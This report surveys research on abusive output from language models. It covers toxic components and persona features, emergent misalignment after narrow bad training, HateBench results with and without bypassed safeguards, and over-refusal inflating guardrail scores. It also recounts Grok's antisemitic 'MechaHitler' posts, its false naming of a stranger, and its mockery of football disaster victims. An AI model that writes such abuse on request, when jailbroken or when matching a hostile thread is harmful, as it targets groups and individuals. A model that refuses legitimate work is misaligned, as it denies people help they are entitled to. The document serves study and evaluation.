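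Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, investigated how GPT-2 medium, a small base model, produces abuse. A language model processes text in layers, each containing thousands of components that respond to patterns in the text so far. When component *i* responds, it adds *mᵢvᵢ* to the model's internal state, where *vᵢ* is a fixed vector (a list of numbers) and *mᵢ* is how strongly the text triggers the component. This changes a word's logit, the score used to calculate its probability, by *mᵢ* times the match between *vᵢ* and the word's own vector. A component whose vector matches insulting words therefore makes insults more likely when triggered.

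The researchers found such components by training a simple classifier to recognise toxic comments from the model's internal state, then looking for vectors that pointed in the same direction as the classifier's. Subtracting one of these vectors as the model wrote reduced the average toxicity of its output from 0.453 to 0.305. They then trained GPT-2 on pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations, using a form of preference alignment, and toxicity fell to 0.208.

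This training left almost every parameter nearly unchanged, including those of the toxic components. The components remained, but many tiny changes in earlier layers shifted the model's internal state so that it triggered them less strongly. As a check, Lee and colleagues made a small change to the trained model, and its toxicity rose to 0.458, slightly above the original level.

*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) later corrected part of this account. It found that weaker triggering of the toxic components explained only 2.5 to 24 percent of the reduction in toxicity, depending on the model, so most of the reduction must have come from changes elsewhere. The mechanism is therefore more complicated than bypassing a few components, but the finding doesn't suggest that the training erased them. Both studies measured how toxic the models' continuations were, and neither used a model that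 could refuse a request in conversation.

### Would cleaner training text help?

If safety training leaves the ability in place, developers could instead remove abuse from the pretraining text so that the model never learns to produce it. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the opposite approach of including abuse in that text. They argued that a model that has seen very little abuse may represent the concept poorly, which would make it hard to suppress.

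A model represents concepts as directions in its internal space, and these directions overlap because there are more concepts than dimensions. Li and colleagues defined a concept's entanglement as the largest overlap between its direction and that of any other concept, on a scale from 0 (at right angles to all of them) to 1 (along the same line as another). If toxicity is highly entangled with something harmless, pushing the model away from one also disturbs the other. In a tiny model with 12 concepts and 4 dimensions, a rare concept became less entangled as the researchers added training examples of it.

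They then trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about one billion parameters, on a fixed amount of filtered web text plus enough 4chan text to make up 0 to 25 percent of the total. Some of the later treatments used steering, which shifts the model's internal state away from toxicity as it writes. The table gives the average toxicity of continuations of the RealToxicityPrompts sentences, on a scale from 0 to 100.

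| Treatment after pretraining | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Weak steering | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 13.3 | 7.1 |
| Instruction tuning | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| Preference alignment | 29.7 | 13.0 |

Training on 4chan text made the untreated model more toxic. After every treatment, however, the model trained on 4chan text was less toxic than the one trained without it. The difference was large for preference alignment and small for instruction tuning. With steering, toxicity was lowest when about 10 percent of the training data came from 4chan, and it rose again above that share. Strong steering also harmed general language ability more in the 4chan model, so the comparison under strong steering is not quite fair.

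The result is a good reason to doubt that removing every abusive page from the training data produces the safest model. It doesn't establish how much abusive text to include when training a large model, because Olmo-1B is tiny by current standards. Li and colleagues advise developers to find the right proportion by experiment. The benefit also depends on the later treatment, and anyone who uses the base model without it gets the most toxic version in the table.

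### Harmful output in models that refuse

Lee's and Li's experiments used small models and measured toxicity. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), Orgad, Wei and colleagues studied larger open-weight models that developers had trained to refuse harmful requests, mainly Llama 3.1 8B and two sizes of Qwen2.5. They collected harmful replies and, for each parameter, estimated how much setting it to zero would reduce the probability of those replies. They then set the most influential parameters to zero, except those that also mattered for ordinary tasks.

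Removing about 0.0005 to 0.001 percent of a language model's parameters sharply reduced harmful output, even when its safeguards were bypassed. In a model with eight billion parameters, that is 40,000 to 80,000 parameters. The same parameters mattered for several kinds of harm. When the researchers chose them using only requests for malicious software, removing them also reduced hate speech. After the removal, a model that could not refuse often produced incoherent text instead of the harmful reply.

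The altered models had not forgotten what harmful text was, so this was not the deletion that Lee and colleagues failed to find. They could still recognise a harmful request and explain why it was dangerous, and retraining on a few harmful examples largely restored their ability to comply. They also followed instructions less well and refused ordinary questions about money more often. Orgad and colleagues point out that these parameters are necessary for harmful output but not sufficient, since a model reduced to them alone does not work.

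The separation between harmful and ordinary abilities was much weaker in base models. In OLMo 3, whose developers published versions from successive stages of training, it grew gradually and increased most after preference alignment. Safety training therefore seems to gather part of what the model needs for harmful replies into a small set of parameters, as well as teaching it to refuse. The researchers could not fully distinguish the effect of safety training from that of additional training in general, although instruction tuning alone did not produce the same separation in Mistral 7B.

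These tests covered five categories, including hate speech but not personal insults or harassment. The models were also much smaller than the leading commercial systems of 2026, whose parameters outside researchers cannot examine in this way.

### The characters a model has learned

The effect of persona instructions raises the possibility that a model contains something like a stock villain character, which the right context brings out. OpenAI researchers found evidence for this while studying emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad answers, such as insecure computer code, can make it give malicious answers on unrelated subjects. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) compared the internal state of GPT-4o before and after such training.

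The researchers used a tool that breaks the model's internal state into about 2.1 million features, which are directions that each tend to correspond to a recognisable property of the text. They picked out 1,000 features that had become more active and tested the effect of strengthening each one. The feature with the greatest influence on malicious behaviour was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it in ordinary GPT-4o produced answers in the style of a comically evil character, and weakening it in the badly trained models suppressed their malicious answers. The feature also became active on persona instructions that users had written to get around safety training.

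The name can mislead, because the study counted answers that showed an intention to harm or control people, or that promoted illegal or unethical acts, rather than abusive text. Other influential features included several for sarcasm and one for scathing reviews, which may have more to do with ordinary insults. The study also included a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse. Before any training on bad answers, only 7 percent of its answers counted as malicious, and these fell into a few narrow areas. A model without refusals is thus not hostile by default, and still needs a request or some other context to become so.

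Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for the origin of persona features in four open-weight models. They searched one million web documents for those most closely connected with the features, and repeatedly found stories about villains, domination and characters who set out to do harm. Strengthening a single feature turned as many as 62 percent of a normal model's answers malicious. This supports the idea that models learn hostile characters from stories as well as from people being hostile online. If so, the ability would be even harder to filter out, because a developer can exclude an abusive message board more easily than every novel with a cruel character.

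*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) questions whether a villain persona fully explains why models turn malicious after bad training. It compares models' answers to a questionnaire about moral values. When GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Qwen3 played toxic characters, they gave low ratings to care and fairness. Versions trained on insecure code still rated both highly, and raised their ratings for other values. None of the eight toxic characters matched that pattern, which suggests that the narrow training had damaged the models' normal assistant persona instead of simply replacing it with a villain. This objection has less force against the simpler claim that a model can play a hostile character when a user asks for one.

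*The Assistant Axis* (2026) tests that claim more directly. The researchers measured how far 275 roles moved models from their usual assistant persona, then made a harmful request. Models further from the assistant persona gave harmful replies more often, but the correlation was moderate (0.39 to 0.52), so distance accounted for roughly 15 to 27 percent of the variation. The character also mattered, as "demon" produced more harmful replies than "angel" even though the two were about equally far from the assistant.

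## Which models write abuse on request, and which refuse?

Whether a model writes abuse on request seems to depend more on its safety training than on its size or on whether anyone can download it. In the most detailed public test, conducted in 2026, three OpenAI models, one of them open-weight, wrote no hate speech. A small model from the French company Mistral wrote hate speech in response to about two-thirds of the same requests, though many of those requests were designed to bypass safeguards. Independent researchers have mostly tested small or older models, so much of the evidence about the leading commercial models comes from their developers.

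### HateBench and its replication

Shen and colleagues created HateBench to study hate speech detectors. They needed machine-written hate speech, so they asked six models for it and recorded the replies. They used six short requests about a group of people, three negative and three positive or neutral. They applied each request to 34 groups defined by religion, race, origin, gender, sexual orientation or disability, and sent each version three times because a model's replies vary. This gave 6 × 34 × 3 = 612 requests.

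Every model received the full set three times, once normally and twice with its safeguards bypassed, for a total of 1,836 requests. Two researchers labelled each reply as hateful, not hateful or a refusal, and a third gave an opinion when they disagreed.

Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026), in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, repeated the experiment with the same six models and three more: GPT-5-nano, a small version of GPT-5, and two open-weight models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Mistral-7B-Instruct. They had 16,524 replies to label, so they used another model, GPT-5-mini, to do it. The table shows how many of each model's 1,836 replies were hateful and how many were refusals.

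| Model | Hateful, 2025 study | Hateful, 2026 replication | Refusals, 2025 study | Refusals, 2026 replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1,079 | 455 | 335 | 1,043 |
| GPT-4 | 321 | 0 | 789 | 1,137 |
| Vicuna | 703 | 874 | 693 | 201 |
| Baichuan2 | 677 | 873 | 339 | 111 |
| Dolly2 | 551 | 857 | 319 | 8 |
| OPT | 310 | 742 | 703 | 24 |
| GPT-5-nano | – | 0 | – | 1,521 |
| GPT-OSS | – | 0 | – | 1,520 |
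| Mistral-7B-Instruct | – | 1,253 | – | 6 |

The 2025 figures are those that Shen and colleagues published. The replication misprints GPT-4's 321 as 312.

The number of hateful replies fell from 321 to none for GPT-4, and from 1,079 to 455 for GPT-3.5. Becker and colleagues found that neither of two methods of bypassing safeguards still worked on GPT-4, and only one still worked on GPT-3.5. Both methods were public before the 2025 study, so OpenAI had time to block them. The fall is good evidence that OpenAI did so, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 would withstand a new method.

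Models in both studies wrote hateful replies far more often when their safeguards were bypassed. In the first study, 9 percent of replies to ordinary requests were hateful (340 of 3,672), compared with 45 percent when the safeguards were bypassed (3,301 of 7,344). In the replication, the figures were 13 percent (734 of 5,508) and 39 percent (4,320 of 11,016).

The rates for ordinary requests look low partly because half the requests were positive or neutral, and partly because three models in the replication wrote no hate speech. The other six received 1,836 ordinary negative requests in total. If all 734 hateful replies answered those requests, the six models complied with 40 percent of them, even though no one tried to bypass their safeguards.

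The figures for bypassed safeguards have a different problem, because the bypass itself can apparently make a model hostile, whatever the user asks about. Mistral-7B-Instruct wrote 1,253 hateful replies but received only 918 negative requests. If the labels are right, at least 335 of the hateful replies answered positive or neutral requests, most likely with safeguards bypassed.

### How far to trust the counts

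Becker and colleagues tested the four older open-weight models, Vicuna, Baichuan2, Dolly2 and OPT, in the same versions that Shen and colleagues had used. All four produced more hateful replies than in the earlier test, and OPT's count more than doubled. Because the models had not changed, the increase must come from chance, from differences in how the two teams ran them, or from the labels.

The labels probably explain a good part of it. Becker and colleagues checked 900 of GPT-5-mini's labels by hand and disagreed with 112 (12.4 percent). GPT-5-mini had labelled harmless text as hateful 58 times and hateful text as harmless 19 times, so it tended to overcount hateful text. For OPT, they disagreed with 36 percent of the labels. The people who labelled text for the first study also agreed with each other least about OPT, with a score of 0.61 compared with 0.95 for GPT-3.5, where 1 is perfect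 agreement.

The first study's count of 703 refusals from OPT is also suspicious, because OPT is a base model and nobody had trained it to refuse. The label was formally called "not applicable", and the labellers may have used it for garbled or irrelevant text as well. Becker and colleagues could not find the cause of the discrepancy because the published data left out the replies with that label.

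The zeros for GPT-4, GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS are more trustworthy, because the judge, GPT-5-mini, tends to overcount hate speech and still found none. In the hand-checked sample, it made no mistakes on GPT-5-nano or GPT-OSS, and its only mistakes on GPT-4 were classifying refusals as harmless answers.

It is less clear how far the zeros apply to other requests and models. The six requests are simple, and Shen and colleagues took them from earlier work on ChatGPT, so newer models may have learned to decline very similar wording. All six concern groups, so the test doesn't show how the models respond to requests to harass a particular person. GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS are also much smaller than the leading commercial models. Mistral-7B-Instruct, which Becker and colleagues present as recent, belongs to a family that dates from 2023, so its score may not represent Mistral's current products.

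The result for GPT-OSS shows that an open-weight model can refuse as consistently as a closed one when its developer has trained it to. But anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safety training.

Operators can also steer a model into writing abuse that it would otherwise refuse to write. OpenAI lets users publish custom versions of ChatGPT with their own standing instructions, and Shen and colleagues found some in its store that users had designed to write hateful posts. One, called "Hate", produced a hateful Facebook post when asked only for a Facebook post.

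### Replies to hateful messages

HateBench measures responses to requests. A model may also join in when a user sends it something hateful without asking for anything, as some early chatbots did. In *Decoding Hate*, Piot and Parapar (2025) sent hateful messages to seven models from 2023 and 2024 and used a classifier to label the replies. The messages came from two collections, one with more slurs and slang than the other.

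On the collection with fewer slurs, the classifier labelled as hateful 68 percent of Llama 2's replies, 59 percent of Mistral 7B's and 50 percent of Llama 3's. It labelled 16 percent of GPT-3.5's replies as hateful, and about 5 percent of GPT-4's and Gemini Pro's. Piot and Parapar found no clear link between a model's size and its share of hateful replies, and they attribute the differences to safeguards and the choice of training data.

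Vicuna gave hateful replies to 17 percent of the messages in the collection with fewer slurs and 37 percent of those in the collection with more, as expected given that context affects a model's wording. Most of the other models gave fewer hateful replies to the collection with more slurs. Their safety training may have covered obvious slurs better than hateful arguments in ordinary language.

Llama 2's high rate is surprising because the researchers used the version Meta had trained for chat. They gave the models hateful messages without a task or context and observed how the models completed them. If they also left out the formatting that marks a user's turn, Llama 2 may have continued the messages, as a base model would, instead of answering them. The figure would then reflect how the model behaves outside its normal setting, which can still matter to a programmer who builds on it carelessly.

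The researchers then read 1,600 replies themselves, choosing messages to which at least one model had given an apparently hateful answer. On the collection with fewer slurs, 96 percent of GPT-3.5's replies were counter-speech, meaning that they challenged the message without insulting anyone. Gemini Pro declined to continue, or returned an error, in 81 percent of cases. Neither model spread much hate, but only GPT-3.5 usually gave the user a reason to reconsider, which is why Piot and Parapar prefer counter-speech. They acknowledge that it can backfire if it provokes more incivility.

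An operator who deployed one of these models could have prevented most of its hateful replies with a few sentences in the system prompt. Mistral's optional "safe" instruction reduced its model's hateful replies from 59 to 27 percent on one collection and from 43 to 18 percent on the other. For Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, the researchers' own instruction to avoid hate speech reduced it more than an instruction to provide counter-speech. Retraining worked about as well as the best instruction for Llama 2 but less well for Mistral 7B.

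### Antisemitism and Ethiopian languages

Broad tests can miss abuse that draws on a particular history. The Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, tested 17 open-weight models for its report *The Safety Divide*. It sent each model ten prompts, ten times each. Some prompts concerned antisemitic stereotypes or Holocaust denial, while others asked about weapons or the locations of synagogues.

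The prompt that asked for Holocaust denial led to harmful content in 14 percent of replies. None of the open-weight models refused a prompt about an old antisemitic conspiracy theory, but their replies were not necessarily harmful, because a model can answer such a prompt by explaining that the theory is false. ADL argues that models should refuse some requests and answer others in ways that steer the user away from hate.

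ADL combined its measurements into a "guardrail score" out of 100. Among the open-weight models in the main comparison, Microsoft's Phi-4 scored highest, with 84, and Google's Gemma-3 scored lowest, with 57. These scores also cover the questions about weapons, so they do not rank how readily the models write antisemitic text. ADL describes the study as exploratory and warns that its prompt set is narrow.

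Ibrahim, Mulford and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Large Language Models as Detectors or Instigators of Hate Speech*, studied Ethiopia, where social media has carried incitement between ethnic groups. They asked five models for hate speech against people with a specific combination of identities, and all five wrote it. Small models from Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family complied immediately and explained, unprompted, how their text met the request. GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B also complied, but did not do so immediately.

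The study gives no success rates, so it shows that these models could write targeted hate speech but not how often they would do so. Four of the five were small open-weight models. All these requests were in English, so the results don't show whether the models would write convincing abuse in Amharic, Afaan Oromo or Tigrigna.

The same researchers did test whether models could recognise hate speech in those languages. They gave each model 1,000 posts per language, half of them hateful, so guessing would be right about 50 percent of the time. No model exceeded 54 percent accuracy in any of the three Ethiopian languages, whereas the best result for English was 90.5 percent. Mistral 7B caught every hateful post in Amharic, but only because it labelled nearly all the posts as hateful.

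This weakness could affect refusals, because a model that cannot tell hateful Amharic from ordinary Amharic has little basis for refusing to write hateful text. The researchers plan to test requests in these languages next. Until someone does, a model's good refusal record in English is weak evidence that it will refuse similar requests from Ethiopian users in their own languages.

### What developers report about newer models

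The main public source on the leading commercial models is the system card, a report on capabilities and safety that a developer publishes with a new model. OpenAI's system card *GPT-5.6* (August 2026) gives separate scores for hate. Each score is the share of replies that did not break OpenAI's rules. The test used difficult conversations based on real use, which OpenAI selected because its existing models were not yet handling them well. OpenAI tested the models without the additional filters that protect ChatGPT.

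GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.982 for hate, and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna scored 0.965. The June version of the previous model, GPT-5.5 Instant, also scored 0.965, but earlier versions had scored a perfect 1.000. OpenAI found no statistically significant difference between either new model and the June version.

The differences may be tiny. A set of 57 conversations would produce exactly these figures if Sol failed once and Luna twice, though larger sets could too. The slight drop from 1.000 doesn't show that OpenAI's models are becoming more hateful. OpenAI also deliberately chose hard cases, so the scores don't mean that ChatGPT writes hate speech in 2 percent of conversations. The card has no separate score for harassment, so it doesn't show how the models respond to requests for abuse of a particular person.

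OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra did as well as GPT-5.6 Sol or better across the company's safety tests, and was much harder to manipulate into breaking its rules. The fixed set of manipulation attempts covered biological, violent and cybersecurity risks, but not hate speech. The improvement may well extend to hate speech, since the model learned general resistance to such attempts.

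Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 performed much like its previous models on prompts related to its usage policy, which prohibits many kinds of requests. It also found that they very rarely refused harmless requests on these subjects.

Developers know their models best, and OpenAI's tests have the advantage over HateBench of using real conversations. But developers also have a commercial interest in good results, and outsiders cannot rerun a test that depends on users' private conversations. Independent tests of the largest models, using requests for harassment as well as hate speech, would help show how far to trust these scores.

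### Why a refusal rate can mislead

Most of these studies count how often a model refuses or complies. These rates don't measure how harmful the text is when a model complies. For example, two models might each refuse 95 of 100 requests to insult a particular woman. If one calls her a clown in the remaining five cases and the other writes threats that mention her street and her children's school, the second model is far more dangerous.

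*HarmProfile* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared the content of more than 80,000 harmful outputs from 23 models, collected under conditions in which safeguards fail. For harassment, Grok's vocabulary was more sexual and closer to slurs. Google's Gemma, Xiaomi's MiMo and Zhipu AI's GLM tended to belittle the target and use comparisons with rubbish or filth. In one of the paper's examples, DeepSeek wrote step-by-step instructions for harassing someone, and in another, Kimi invented realistic personal details to put pressure on the target.

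A word filter is more likely to stop a slur than a calm message full of plausible personal details, and the calm message may frighten the recipient more. The descriptions of DeepSeek and Kimi each rest on a single example, so they are weaker evidence of how a model usually writes than the vocabulary comparisons are.

Ma and colleagues also scored harmfulness from 0 to 1, and the models' averages ranged from 0.40 to 0.70 across 15 kinds of harm. Half of this score came from an AI judge that compared two outputs and chose the one with more actionable dangerous information. This test makes sense for instructions to build a weapon but is odd for insults, which can be very cruel without containing any information. The descriptions are therefore more useful than the scores for abusive text.

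The study also measured how varied the harmful output was. More capable models covered a wider range of topics (correlation 0.55). Their output also tended to be more harmful, but that correlation was weaker (0.35) and could easily be due to chance.

In a longer run on hate speech alone, DeepSeek-V4-Flash produced over 5,000 texts, and new themes became rare after about 3,000. But when the researchers gave it 100 topics it had not covered, it wrote about all of them. A person who supplies new targets and grievances can therefore get more variety than the model produces when it chooses its own.

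HarmProfile used conditions meant to make models fail, so its results do not rank models by how readily they comply with an ordinary request. It includes no Claude models, and for several companies it includes only smaller models, such as GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

### When refusing is the wrong answer

Models can also refuse too often, declining harmless or legitimate requests. A novelist may need convincing lines for a bully, and a satirist may want to mock a minister. Moderators and researchers need models that will read and discuss hateful text. The HateBench replication, for example, used GPT-5-mini to label thousands of hateful replies, which would have been impossible if the model had refused.

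A measure that rewards refusals can hide this cost. ADL calculated its guardrail score from three rates: how often a model refused, how often its reply contained harmful content, and how often it was evasive, for example by offering harmful content "for educational purposes only". With *a* and *b* as weights that depend on the prompt, the formula is:

score = *a* × (refusal rate) + *b* × (1 − evasion rate) + (1 − *a* − *b*) × (1 − harmful rate)

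A model that refuses every prompt has a refusal rate of 1 and rates of 0 for evasion and harm, so it gets a perfect score of *a* + *b* + (1 − *a* − *b*) = 1. A model that answers every prompt with a careful rebuttal has a refusal rate of 0, so it can score at most 1 − *a*. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scored 0.99 largely because it refused almost everything. ADL recognised the problem and left this model out of most of its results.

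The formula also affects how to interpret ADL's comparison of two closed models, GPT-5 and the older GPT-4o. GPT-5 scored 0.75 and GPT-4o scored 0.94. GPT-5 refused in 69 percent of cases, compared with 82 percent for GPT-4o, and ADL's software found harmful content in 26 percent of GPT-5's replies and in none of GPT-4o's. But OpenAI had designed GPT-5 to give safe partial answers where an older model might refuse. The software searched for keywords, including "racist" and "discriminate", so it could flag a reply for explaining that a stereotype is racist. ADL also reviewed replies by hand, but it acknowledges that it may have misclassified some and that GPT-5's lower score does not necessarily mean its answers were worse.

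GPT-5-nano's 1,521 refusals in the HateBench replication need similar care, because they may not show severe excessive refusal. Half of its 1,836 requests were positive or neutral, and it must have declined at least 603 of those. But it gave 315 harmless answers, close to the 306 positive or neutral requests sent in the ordinary way. Most likely, it answered nearly all of those 306 and refused almost everything that came with an attempt to bypass its safeguards, however innocent the request. Refusing harmless requests that come with such an attempt affects ordinary users very little.

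A better test measures safety and helpfulness separately. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra compares how safely each model handles harmful requests with how helpful it is on legitimate ones. OpenAI reports that Astra improved on both and is less likely to add needless or judgmental caveats to its answers.

Testers still have to decide which requests are legitimate. If a model refuses to write a savage joke about a minister, a tester who considers the joke satire will mark the refusal as a failure, while one who considers it abuse will mark it as a success. Two careful testers could therefore rank the same models differently without either making a mistake.

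## Are public chatbots still turned abusive by their users?

Users still get public chatbots to write abusive posts, but they no longer need to dictate the words as they did with Tay. The best-documented recent cases involve Grok, which xAI built into the social network X. In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler after xAI changed its instructions. In March 2026, users got vulgar posts from Grok just by asking for them.

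Grok is easier to study than most chatbots because it answers in public. A user tags its account, usually under someone else's post, and Grok replies in the same thread. It may therefore be responding to what strangers have written as well as to the user's question.

### Grok in July 2025

For weeks, Musk had promised an overhaul of Grok, complaining that it was "parroting legacy media". On 4 July 2025, he announced that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly". According to Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, xAI changed the system prompt that same weekend, instructing Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased and not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims.

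The antisemitic posts appeared on Tuesday, 8 July. An account named Cindy Steinberg, apparently run by a troll, had insulted children who died in a flood at a Christian summer camp in Texas. Grok responded with a catchphrase that antisemites use about Jewish surnames. When users asked what it meant, Grok produced stereotypes about Jews. Another user asked which 20th-century figure would be best suited to deal with the problem, and Grok named Hitler. It then approvingly described measures from the Holocaust. It also began calling itself "MechaHitler", after a character in a video game.

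Grok also claimed that a woman in a screenshot was the account's owner. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) found what appears to be the source video on TikTok, posted in 2021, four years before the flood. The woman seems to have had no connection with the account, so Grok had linked a stranger to it in a thread full of angry people, which could have done her more harm than the insults.

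Other users joined in as the posts spread. Neo-Nazi accounts prompted Grok to recommend a second Holocaust, and some users got it to write violent descriptions of rape. Turkey blocked some access to the chatbot, and Poland planned to report xAI to the European Commission. By Tuesday afternoon Grok had stopped giving text replies in public. xAI removed the "politically incorrect" instruction the same day and began deleting posts.

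### Competing explanations

Musk initially blamed Grok for being "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please and be manipulated", as he wrote on 9 July. xAI gave a fuller explanation later that week, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length. According to xAI, an update to the software around the model added a set of outdated instructions at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July and was active for 16 hours.

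xAI said that it had identified the responsible lines through ablations, which are experiments that remove one part of a system at a time to see what changes. One line told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and a third told it to reply like a human and be engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to put engaging the user ahead of its "core values". They also made it reinforce hateful views already present in a thread when it should have refused.

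This explanation is plausible, since a hostile thread makes a hostile reply more probable and an instruction to match its tone would make it more so. *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (KOST 103.5, 2025) quotes xAI's statement that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model", which is harder to accept. The statement may be true if it means only that xAI had not changed the model's parameters. But the three lines contain nothing about Jews, so the stereotypes must have come from the thread, from search results or from what the model had learned in training. Patrick Hall, a data ethics lecturer who spoke to NPR, pointed to training on unfiltered online text. A model with stronger safety training might have copied the rude tone without praising Hitler.

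Musk's explanation that users manipulated Grok covers only some of the posts. The question about a 20th-century figure was clearly leading, but the user asked it after Grok had brought up the surname. Engadget reports that some of the Nazi references appeared without any prompting. The historian Angus Johnston called the manipulation explanation "easily falsified", as cited in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist antisemitic posts*.

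The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* dismisses xAI's account as a "flimsy excuse" and traces the episode to Musk's efforts to build his own politics into Grok. Both explanations could be true, since the outdated lines could have been the immediate cause and Musk's aims the reason they were written. The timing gives xAI's account some support, because the weekend's changes were in place before 8 July but the worst posts came within hours of the later update. However, the "politically incorrect" instruction was still active for much of that period, so the two sets of instructions may have combined to produce the posts. In its statement, xAI gave the conclusions of its experiments but not the results, which would have helped to settle the question.

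In an earlier incident, in May 2025, Grok began mentioning "white genocide" in South Africa without provocation, in replies to questions about baseball, animals and taxes. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" to the system prompt.

### The fix, and a meme that came back

xAI removed the outdated code, restructured the system around it and published the new system prompt. According to The Decoder, the new prompt allowed Grok to ignore users who tried to force a partisan answer to a political question. It also still encouraged politically incorrect claims, provided that they rested on "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims". xAI had thus restored a stricter version of the instruction it had withdrawn on 8 July. That is consistent with its finding that other lines were to blame, but it did little to reassure critics who blamed this one.

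Within days the same material resurfaced through web search. Musk had launched a new model, Grok 4, on 9 July. When users asked for its surname, it searched the internet, found the viral posts and answered "MechaHitler". xAI acknowledged the problem in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) and changed the prompt again. A Grok 4 system prompt reproduced in *Don't Change My View* (2025), a study of political bias in language models, includes an instruction to reject any "inappropriate or vulgar" earlier Grok posts that appear in search results.

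### "Vulgar" posts in March 2026

In early March 2026, X users began asking Grok for "vulgar" comments on various subjects. Several requests concerned football clubs, and Grok responded by writing about the clubs' worst disasters. It blamed Liverpool supporters for the 1989 crush at Hillsborough stadium, in which 97 fans died, and insulted the city of Liverpool. Police had originally blamed the fans too, but inquests in 2016 found that the victims had been unlawfully killed. Grok also wrote abuse about the deaths at Heysel stadium and about Diogo Jota, a Liverpool forward who had died.

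Supporters of other clubs were also targets. A request about Manchester United produced a post about the 1958 Munich air disaster, which killed 23 people, including eight players. Sky Sports' *Grok posts about fatal football disasters 'sickening', says government* reports that an account with Celtic branding asked for vulgarity about Rangers, Celtic's rivals in Glasgow. Grok's reply blamed Rangers for the 1971 Ibrox stadium disaster.

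Sky News found other posts that combined profanities about Islam and Hinduism with racist language, according to *Elon Musk's X grilled over 'appalling and offensive' Grok posts on Hillsborough* (Carroll, 2026). Racist attacks on a religion's followers are hate speech, whereas the football posts were only abusive, because supporting a club is not usually considered the kind of identity that hate speech targets.

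Liverpool and Manchester United complained to X, and Liverpool tried to get the Hillsborough post removed. The UK government called the posts "sickening and irresponsible" and said they went against "British values and decency". Ofcom, the communications regulator, reminded platforms of their legal duties. Ian Byrne, a Liverpool MP who was at Hillsborough in 1989, told reporters he was "deeply horrified" and feared the posts would spread misinformation about the disaster.

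Wifredo Fernández, X's head of global government affairs, conceded to Parliament's foreign affairs committee on 9 March that there had been "some unacceptable responses". He said X had "actioned" the posts and its engineers were investigating. Inside World Football's *Grok's offensive Man Utd and Liverpool posts condemned* reported the same day that some posts had gone but others were still visible.

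Sky Sports later noticed that some requests for "vulgar" comments were getting no reply, and suggested that xAI might have blocked certain terms. If so, the fix resembled the word filter on Microsoft's Zo. It would stop people from copying the trend word for word, but the model would be just as likely to mock the dead when asked in other words.

Grok also wrote in replies to users that it had produced the posts only because they had explicitly asked for vulgar "roasts". That explanation is not evidence of the cause, because a model may have no information about why it produced an earlier reply. The same applies to its July 2025 claim that the name "MechaHitler" was satire. The users' requests are much better evidence, because anyone could read them on X.

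Those requests don't fully explain the posts either, since another chatbot might have refused them. TechRadar's *Elon Musk's Grok sparks outrage with vulgar posts* notes that xAI had marketed Grok as less restrained than its rivals, and that Musk had boasted about it.

### How common is abuse from Grok?

News reports concentrate on the worst posts, so they are a poor guide to what Grok usually writes. Two studies of its public conversations in 2025 suggest that abuse was rare. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, collected 169,137 requests from March to May 2025 and used a language model to sort them by purpose. In over half, users wanted information or asked Grok to verify a claim. The model classed only 0.4 percent, or roughly 680 requests, as harassment, a category that included insults aimed at Grok. It may have classed some requests for abuse as humour, which made up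 9.9 percent and included requests for roasts.

In *@GrokSet*, Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) collected about 1.1 million posts from conversations with Grok between March and early October 2025 and ran Grok's replies through an automatic toxicity classifier. The classifier flagged 366 replies, or 0.09 percent. It labeled 150 of these obscene, 117 generally toxic, 63 insulting and 36 sexually explicit. It found no threats or identity attacks.

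That last result is surprising, because the collection period includes 8 July 2025. One reason the figure is so low is that X had probably deleted many of the worst posts before the researchers could collect them, as they acknowledge. They also sampled only around 150 conversations every six hours in July, so the 16 hours of the faulty update would contribute only about 400 of the study's 182,707 conversations. The classifier may also have missed posts that insinuated something about a surname without using a slur. The figure of 0.09 percent is therefore a lower bound, and as a seven-month average it is a poor guide to the rate on a single day.

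Migliarini and colleagues also read the flagged replies to see what had led to them. Toxic replies rarely came unprompted. In most cases, the user had either asked Grok to write as a particular character or sworn at it and received a reply in the same tone. One of the insulting replies dates from March 2025, almost four months before the faulty update, so Grok's tendency to match a user's tone was not new in July. This doesn't contradict xAI, which described the instructions as outdated and so may have used them earlier in the year.

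### ChatGPT and the parking disputes

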